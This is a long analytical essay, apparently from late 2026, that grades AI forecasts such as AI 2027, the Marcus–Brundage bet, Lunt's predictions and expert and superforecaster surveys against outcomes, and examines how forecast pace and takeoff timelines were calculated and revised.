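- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- write Pulitzer-quality books
- write Oscar-quality screenplays
- make Nobel-quality discoveries
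- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of them by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of many people's forecasts, judged him correct and said AI could perhaps do the reading task.

Marcus and Brundage also bet on whether AI could do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair to him (20 ÷ 22). In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

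The video game task looks much closer to being achieved since GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. The coding task is harder to judge. The AI translation of Bun had 19 known faults, or about one per 28,000 lines, but the agents were copying a finished program rather than working from a description. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so if AI can't write prize-quality books and screenplays, it has to do all of the others. The judges may count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, as long as it would take at most about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

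At the start of 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, his prediction for this year looks correct. His prediction for 2027 is bolder, because that was AI 2027's single most likely year for AGI.

### Taylor Gordon Lunt's list

Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer, wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* in response to AI 2027. He mainly argues that language models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the "deep" thinking that makes new connections. He blames their design. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, passes information through 96 layers to choose each token (a word or part of a word), so it can't do more than 96 steps in sequence before choosing. A model can write out its reasoning and read it back, but Lunt thinks it loses too much information by reducing its internal state to text each time.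 He therefore expected language models to plateau.

One reader replied that the brain may be just as shallow. A conscious reaction takes about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron takes about 1 millisecond to affect its neighbours, so there is time for at most 200 steps. The comparison works for quick reactions but doesn't settle whether models can sustain long, original thought. The models' results since then are better evidence of whether they can.

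Lifland also replied, agreeing that most of the list matched his median expectations, since AI 2027 was roughly his 80th percentile for speed. Most of Lunt's predictions therefore can't show which of them understood AI better. The table covers the predictions most relevant to AI 2027, all for the end of 2027.

| Lunt's prediction | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Probably failed, since AI agents broke into several organisations' systems |
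| AI does not meaningfully improve itself | Doubtful, if METR is right about Anthropic |
| AI does not fully automate AI research | Correct so far |
| AI does not outperform most AI researchers or programmers | Disputed |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Wrong for some projects, such as Bun |
| AI takes many jobs in only a few fields | Correct so far |
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | Wrong so far |
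| AI can beat many video games it has not played before | Largely happened, over a year early |
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Probably failed in mathematics |
| Models still reason in text | Open |
| No government body has the power to pause AI, and no spies steal model weights | No known theft, but the American government reportedly had a model withdrawn for a time |
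| Nobody knows how to align AI safely | Correct so far, on most views |

Lunt's prediction of a plateau is the best test of Lunt's argument because Lifland disagreed with it, though not very confidently. Lifland has been right so far. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has kept rising, and METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But Lifland agreed with Lunt that AI probably wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, so AI's recent results in mathematics count against both.

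Whether the prediction about software projects came true depends on what counts as a project. Agents translated Bun in 11 days, but Demirer and colleagues found that developers who used AI made only 30% more software releases. Lunt thought AI had raised his productivity by less than 25%, which is compatible with METR's trials but below the gain He and colleagues estimated at one company.

### The argument from OpenAI's finances

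The essay "AGI: Probably Not 2027", written in August 2025, argued that AI 2027 amounted to a pitch to OpenAI's investors. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and was on course to lose $8 billion in 2025. At that rate, the $40 billion it was raising would last five years, so it would have to raise more or change course by 2030. The essay argued that competition would stop OpenAI from charging much more for ordinary models, and concluded that the company would probably fail unless something like AI 2027 came true.

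OpenAI's losses have since grown far beyond the essay's figures. At the reported operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, $40 billion would last less than ten months. In October, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But investors have kept funding the company, most recently at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The essay allowed for new funding, so the new investment doesn't refute it, and its deadline is four years away.

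Anthropic's accounts are evidence against the broader claim that an AI company can survive only if a scenario like AI 2027 comes true. Its third-quarter operating loss was only about 3% of revenue, although it has committed to enormous spending on computing.

### Jobs and the economy

Sceptics were also right to expect little effect on the overall economy so far. Todd writes that AI has not had a large effect on GDP or employment, and the American job market was strong in November 2026. In 2025, one forecaster predicted that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs with six more months of improvement.

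Most other forecasters also expected small effects by now, so this success doesn't distinguish the sceptics from them. It also doesn't count much against AI 2027, which did not predict a general collapse in employment for 2026.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades, according to a passage quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*. Because their forecast covers decades, the lack of a sudden transformation in 2026 can't confirm it, although one could soon prove it wrong.

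### Bold forecasts that failed

In 2024, Elon Musk predicted "AI that is smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025, as quoted in Fortune (2025). That was false on any ordinary reading, although AI already beat most people at some tasks. In 2025, he said digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or "next year for sure". It will almost certainly not arrive by the end of 2026 either.

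Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written that autumn, judged that this had not happened. As late as May 2026, AI wrote "more than 80%" of Anthropic's own merged code. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, seven months after Amodei's deadline. Amodei was right about the direction, but his date was too early even for companies that used AI heavily.

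Anthropic also expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Redwood Research gave this a 6% chance. To work out what it would require, Redwood compressed AI 2027's timetable to 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI makes research engineers five times as fast by September 2026 and almost fully automates their work by December. Kokotajlo estimated the actual coding uplift in August at a factor of 2, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI did little research entirely on its own. The forecast is still open, but AI progress is far behind the pace it seems to require.

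Some narrower forecasts came closer. In 2025, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. He was right at a 50% success rate but wrong at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, thought it very likely that a data centre of at least 1 GW would be fully operational before mid-2026. In September, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's ranking had about 946 MW.

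Lists of famous predictions make forecasters look too optimistic. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts and found only one correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce. The site is a weak source because it uses AI models to check its verdicts, but its larger problem is that it picks the "loudest" predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* also found mostly overestimates and warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot to happen. Panels avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions.

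### The AI 2025 survey

In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people forecast how AI would progress by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was far from sceptical. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
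|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's respondents forecast benchmarks well but badly underestimated revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used data from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth rate to that figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between their forecast and actual revenue. AI 2027's revenue forecast for the same date was much closer.

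Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' risks. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened) of 0.26, where 0 is perfect. Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge forecasters by, but respondents did better on benchmarks than on risk.

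People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. The difference was not statistically significant, so accuracy over one year gave little reason to prefer either group's longer-term views.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called LEAP, whose panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). According to Todd, who is on the panel, most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

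Redwood Research had extended METR's trend and got the same 3 hours, along with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The panel's forecast was therefore reasonable given the long-run trend, but horizons had begun to grow faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in an earlier tournament failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. For AI in 2026, extrapolation worked only if the forecaster chose the steeper recent trend.

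LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months before its survey in April and May 2026.

### Was almost everyone too slow?

In his October 2026 comparison, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

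He includes his own mistakes. In August 2025, he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected progress halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one since. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although on a steady exponential trend the score would rise from 4% to 8% in the same amount of time.

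The most extreme miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a $1 million prize each, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians have not yet fully validated the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who expected such progress. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

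Todd's choice of questions favours his conclusion. FrontierMath, the Millennium problems and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark where forecasters also expected slower progress, all involve hard problems with checkable answers. Better reasoning raises performance on all three, so the three underestimates are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. In contrast, the AI 2025 survey's forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and nearly exact for two other benchmarks. Expectations for consumer agents were also much too high. But Todd's revenue evidence is harder to dismiss, because it measures what customers pay rather than test performance.

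Todd also ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts because events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. That estimate comes from AI 2027's authors, and how AI 2027 compares with other forecasts depends on the question. METR's results suggest an 80% time horizon of roughly 7 to 17 hours by the end of 2026. The panel's 3 hours would then be too low by a factor of about 2 to 6, while the 120 hours in AI 2027's central run would be too high by a factor of about 7 to 17. AI 2027 and the superforecasters made similar errors on revenue. AI 2027's $55 billion for the leading company is 19% below Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and the superforecasters' $90 billion is about 24% below the two companies' combined total. On Cybench, AI 2027 was clearly more accurate than the AI 2025 survey.

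### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | No system does more than 4 of the 10 tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Marcus | Agents are far from reliable | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Marcus | AI replaces under 10% of the workforce | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Marcus | Valuations of AI companies may start to fall | End of 2025 | Wrong |
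| Marcus | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open, correct so far |
| Brundage | AI can do 8 of the 10 tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
| Lunt | People acknowledge a plateau in language models | End of 2027 | Open, wrong so far |
| Lunt | AI takes many jobs in only a few fields | End of 2027 | Open, correct so far |
| "AGI: Probably Not 2027" | OpenAI runs out of money unless it raises more or changes course | 2030 | Open |
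| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects take decades | No fixed date | Open |
| Musk | AI is smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman | Agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI arrives | Early 2027 | Open, far behind |
| AI 2025 survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | Too fast (80.9%) |
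| AI 2025 survey | $16 billion combined revenue | End of 2025 | Too slow ($30.4 billion) |
| LEAP panel | 80% time horizon of about 3 hours | End of 2026 | Too slow (reached in April) |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion combined revenue | End of 2026 | Too slow (passed by July) |
| Todd | 80% time horizon of 6 hours | End of 2026 | Open, roughly on track |
| AI researchers | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 | Open, probably far too slow |

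## How fast has reality moved against the scenario overall?

AI 2027's authors estimate that events up to the start of 2026 moved about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and that events up to August moved 70% to 90% as fast. Both figures depend heavily on how they weighted their predictions, and on several guesses. They moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. By November they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as in the scenario.

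### How the authors calculated the February grade

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It calculated a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions from the scenario, averaged these within categories such as computing power or revenue and valuation, and then averaged the categories. The 65% figure summarises results from different ways of averaging, which ranged from 58% to 66%.

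The simple mean of the 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The project considered these figures less useful because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which it sees as a weaker sign of progress than what AI can do.

To see how much this choice can matter, suppose the seven compute predictions had an average pace of 95%, an invented figure. For all 15 predictions to average 75%, the other eight must average 57.5%. Counting every prediction equally gives compute 47% of the weight. If compute were instead one of five equally weighted categories, it would have 20%, and the overall pace would fall to 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 57.5 = 65%.

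Averaging by category reduces the influence of compute but gives more influence to categories with few predictions. One of these, AI's effect on the speed of research, got 17%, mainly because its starting point had been lowered. If only the growth had been graded, and had received 100%, the average of five equal categories would rise by almost 17 points, while the average of 15 single predictions would rise by less than 6. Similarly, changing the time-horizon grade from 66% to 104% raises the five-category average by almost 8 points and the 15-prediction average by 2.5.

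The overall estimate also averages speeds rather than times, which favours the scenario. Revenue grew at about 116% of the scenario's pace and valuation at 44%, for an average of 80%. But at those speeds, a change that takes 10 months in the scenario takes 8.6 months for revenue and 22.7 for valuation. Those times average 15.7 months, a pace of 64%.

The February data are therefore compatible with an overall pace anywhere from about 60% to 85%, depending on which reasonable method the grader prefers.

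### From a pace to a date

In AI 2027, takeoff begins with the automation of coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months would take about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), so takeoff would begin in December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication. At the same pace, those 33 months would take about 51, so superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029.

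| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | February summary | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions, February | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

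The choice between the lowest and highest February figures moves the start of the takeoff by 11 months and superintelligence by 17.

The AI Futures Project did not adopt the dates in the 65% row because it expected growth in training compute and the human research workforce to slow, which would delay progress before AI's own contribution is counted. To estimate the delay, it calibrated its newer model to match the simple sum's takeoff dates without the slowdown, then added the slowdown. The takeoff then ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, taking two years instead of the scenario's one. The model leaves out AI's help in designing better chips, which would bring the dates forward again.

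At a pace of 75%, the superhuman coder would arrive around the start of November 2027, because the scenario dates it to March 2027, about 23 months after publication. But in August the AI Futures Project calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at the same pace. Its sum was

(2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 + 2025.25 = 2027.58,

or about the beginning of August. The date is earlier because the sum starts from January 2027, not March. That is reasonable, since Lifland describes the superhuman coder as a somewhat stronger AI than the automated coder. The August sum also leaves out the expected slowdown in compute and staff, so it shouldn't be compared with the adjusted dates from February.

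All these calculations assume that a delay keeps growing in proportion to elapsed time. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reality was about three months behind after the first nine months. If it stayed three months behind, the takeoff would begin in April 2027, eight months earlier than if the 65% pace continued. In a comment on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo described research uplift as a line with the right slope but a lower start, which fits a fixed delay better than a growing one. Neither assumption fits valuation well, because it fell behind and then partly caught up.

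### The grades of July and August

The AI Futures Project raised its estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In August it gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

The August figure covers a different set of predictions from the February one. The project dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures. This makes sense if the aim is to measure the current pace, but it also removed the SWE-bench Verified forecast, one of the scenario's clearest misses. The project skipped the forecast for DeepCent's computing power because it had too little data. It also began to grade AI's effect on research separately for public models and those companies use internally.

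If the grades were comparable, they would imply that progress had sped up a good deal relative to the scenario. A pace of 65% over the first nine months covers about 5.9 months of the scenario, and a pace of 75% over the 16.5 months to mid-August covers about 12.4. Reality would then have covered 6.5 months of the scenario in the last 7.5 months, a pace of 87%. An August figure of 70% would make that 76%, and one of 90% would make it 120%. Because the overall pace is averaged from April 2025, it could still be below 100% after events had begun to move faster than in the scenario.

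The largest error in August was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey the project used showed no increase. The authors thought AI had obviously become more prominent and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, but changing a measure after a bad result would make the grade less trustworthy.

They also graded the story itself, and considered the early 2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter, on China, more of a miss. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches the third of RAND's five security levels. They judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached it, partly because neither company was secure against current AI agents.

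### Are the authors fair graders?

AI 2027 made its writers famous, so they have an obvious interest in giving it a good grade. There is some evidence that they weren't simply flattering themselves. They gave themselves 17% for research uplift although they could have argued for more, chose the category average over the more favourable single-prediction average, and published their spreadsheet so that others could try different weights.

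Their guesses are a bigger problem. Lifland told Second Thoughts that the uplift figure was an educated guess, and the AI Futures Project told a reader that it wished it had better estimates. The size of the largest training run is also a guess. When the same people estimate both the predicted and the actual values, an honest mistake in their view of AI can affect both.

The 15 predictions are also not a fair sample of what AI 2027 claims. They are the claims that happened to have numbers, and nearly half concern computing power. Apart from time horizons, AI 2027 made no predictions for the harder benchmarks that its authors now consider most important, because those benchmarks did not exist yet. The claims about politics, China and AI safety mostly have no measured pace. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's grading contrasted its rigorous treatment of the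 numbers with its treatment of the descriptions, many of which the project judged simply by whether they seemed correct.

### An independent tracker

An AI consultant in Hamburg with no connection to AI 2027's authors created the *AI 2027 tracker*, which gives each of its 53 claims a page with evidence for and against it. AI agents gather the evidence, at first monthly and later weekly, and he approves each status change himself. In April 2026, the statuses were as follows:

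| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

He counts 27 of the 53 claims, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track, and says this broadly agrees with the authors' 65%. But the 51% is a share of claims, while the 65% is a speed. A forecast whose claims all came true half a year late would score zero on the tracker's measure but quite well on pace. Without the 22 claims that were still emerging or untestable, the tracker's success rate would be 27 out of 31, or 87%.

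The tracker's categories also seem to obscure some delays. Its author writes that most predictions about AI's capabilities are running behind, yet only four of the 53 predictions are marked "behind". Some late ones are presumably among the 13 marked "emerging". The tracker's grades are also calibrated using the AI Futures Project's, so the agreement between them is not fully independent evidence.

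*Checking in on AI-2027* found that the August 2025 predictions were about one month late, which implies that reality moved at roughly 80% of the scenario's pace. This estimate holds only if a score of 82% on SWE-bench Verified is close enough to the forecast 85%.

### Later, then earlier

The authors forecast several milestones, and press reports often mix them up. An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher could also replace the company's human researchers. The broadest milestone is AGI, which the authors now call "top-expert-dominating AI".

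| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 | |
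| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates are medians, except the one from the authors' November post, which says only that each author thinks the superhuman AI researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027.

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news story based on a Guardian report, said Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. That coding date fit Lifland's median at the time, but Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Kokotajlo wrote on X that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the International AI Safety Report, said many other people had also moved their forecasts later as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

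In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their automated-coder dates about a year and a half earlier. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements and added new models, and the trend looked faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The team also mentioned the rapid growth of Claude Code, and researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automation even sooner than the team did. The 65% grade supported the new dates, because at that pace they expected an automated coder in 2028.

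*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the August changes slight, although Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028 to November 2027. Its simplest method assumes that the extra coding speed from AI, measured as uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the extra speed doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after an adjustment, the date would be November 2027.

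Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons agreed. He noted that the AI 2027 pace gave a similar date, but he moved his final forecast only one month earlier because of it. Lifland set his forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

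The ranges around the medians are also very wide. Lifland put an 80% chance on an automated coder arriving between June 2027 and October 2070, while Kokotajlo's equivalent range ended in April 2030. So the two could agree on the pace of the first 16 months and still disagree profoundly about when an automated coder will arrive.

The forecasters also clarified in August that their dates would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of them had already been assuming this, but their documents had implied the opposite, so part of any change in the forecasts since April could come from the new definition. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to check. If OpenAI and Anthropic pause more of their training in 2027 and the milestones don't arrive, the forecasters can reasonably say that the condition wasn't met.

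### The November shift

METR's report on Anthropic caused the biggest change in the forecasts. Less than three months after the August update, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's date for the superhuman researcher had moved up by about three years. AI 2027 puts that milestone in August 2027.

The authors checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent growth of "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The authors also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those runs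 was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because most of the runs had grown faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in half a year.

Many of these methods rely on information from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If METR overestimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic, several of the dates would all move later. The analysis was published quickly because the matter seemed urgent, and it warns of possible modelling errors. It also has no firm explanation for why the same team's August model considered such a speed-up so unlikely.

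Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody tried to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thought they should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about their internal progress. He warned that small differences in acceleration can move these dates a long way. This applies to the authors' methods, whose results range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

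Others went further than the authors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls such fears an outlier and reports that most people in AI safety still think the worst dangers are more likely years than months away. An unnamed sceptic said METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

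Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* rejects both the original scenario and the authors' recent updates, citing data on real work from OpenAI and Google. It uses little or no data from Anthropic, which Naam says has not released comparable figures, while METR's report concerns Anthropic alone. Both could be right, since AI could double the speed of research at Anthropic, where people still direct it and correct its mistakes, while failing at most long tasks that researchers elsewhere give it to do alone. Success rates on real tasks at Anthropic, measured the way OpenAI measures its own, would best help to decide between the authors' new dates and Naam's objection.

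## How much can the first two years tell us about a fast takeoff?

Most of what happened in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about a fast takeoff, because people who expect one and people who don't made similar predictions for those years. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are better evidence, but they are few and very uncertain.

AI 2027's chapters through 2026 mostly extend trends, while the takeoff in 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development, so the early predictions can come true even if the takeoff doesn't happen. A reader commenting on Second Thoughts called the scenario "really two stories", one in which life goes on normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. They thought AI 2027 treated self-improvement as a switch that solves every remaining problem. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, accepted the chapter on stumbling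 agents but considered each later passage less likely than the one before.

Some accurate early predictions also do little to support the scenario's ending. Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the compute figures without changing the story much, so getting those figures right is only weak evidence for the rest of the story.

### Stretching the schedule

The AI Futures Project describes its method as writing a detailed path into the future, waiting, and then checking whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters measure the pace of events and speed up or slow down the rest of the path to match.

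The last step assumes that the takeoff will run ahead of or behind schedule by the same factor as the years before it. But progress before the takeoff comes mainly from more chips, money and human researchers, while the speed of the takeoff itself depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI's research ability has to double five times during the takeoff and the first doubling takes 6 months. If each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, all five take about 17 months. If each takes 6 months, they take 30 months, and if each takes 30% longer than the last, they take about 54. After the first doubling, nobody could tell these cases apart. If the scenario follows the first case and reality follows the second, reality's pace relative to the scenario is 1 after one doubling, 0.85 after two and 0.55 after five. A forecaster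 who applied the first measurement to the whole takeoff would predict its end 13 months too early.

The method also fails if conditions change partway through, for example if the chip supply grows more slowly or companies pause training. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected for slower growth, and its newer forecasts assume that nobody slows down deliberately.

In his own forecast that February, Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding fully in 2029, about two years later than in the scenario, but he still expected the takeoff to last about a year, as in the scenario. Lifland expected a takeoff of about two years, starting in the early 2030s. The project guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

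### What both sides expected

In his Second Thoughts essay, Newman compares an "explosive" view of AI's future with an "it's complicated" view, in which AI struggles with messy real work and spreads slowly. He originally wrote that the two views' predictions do not diverge until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans. If he is right, a good record for 2025 and 2026 supports both views about equally.

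Lifland replied that, taken literally, this would mean there could be no evidence either way until strong AGI, although much of Newman's essay tries to weigh such evidence. He expected plenty of evidence before then, but thought interpreting it would take care and well-designed experiments. He worried that people would not change their minds in practice, because there might be no obvious proof. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed "do not diverge" to "do not diverge much". He said even the new wording might be too strong.

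The AI 2027 team had already tried to find near-term disagreements with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. In July 2025, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a technology policy think tank, with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. To their surprise, they found no strongly held disagreements about the next few years. In November, both groups listed what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

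They agreed that AI would probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, including SWE-bench, RE-Bench and perhaps ARC-AGI-3. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. Before strong AGI, they expected AI to speed up research, but not dramatically, because automating one part would leave another as the bottleneck. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of AI 2027 only barely agreed, since their median forecasts for its arrival were then 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

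Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected progress to run into other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, but conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. They have also explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

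Some of the two groups' shared expectations did not last long. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both groups had also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make new scientific discoveries on its own. OpenAI's results in mathematics already put that forecast in doubt, at least if mathematics counts as science and the AI needed little human help.

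### An example of updating

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds they gave a claim beforehand by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance, which is odds of 3 to 7. All the numbers in this table are invented.

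| Observation | Chance if a fast takeoff is coming | Chance if it isn't | Belief in a fast takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading AI company's revenue triples in a year | 80% | 70% | 33% |
| Its revenue doesn't triple | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| AI nearly doubles the speed of AI research | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| AI doesn't nearly double it | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| An unreliable report finds that AI nearly doubles it | 54% | 36% | 39% |

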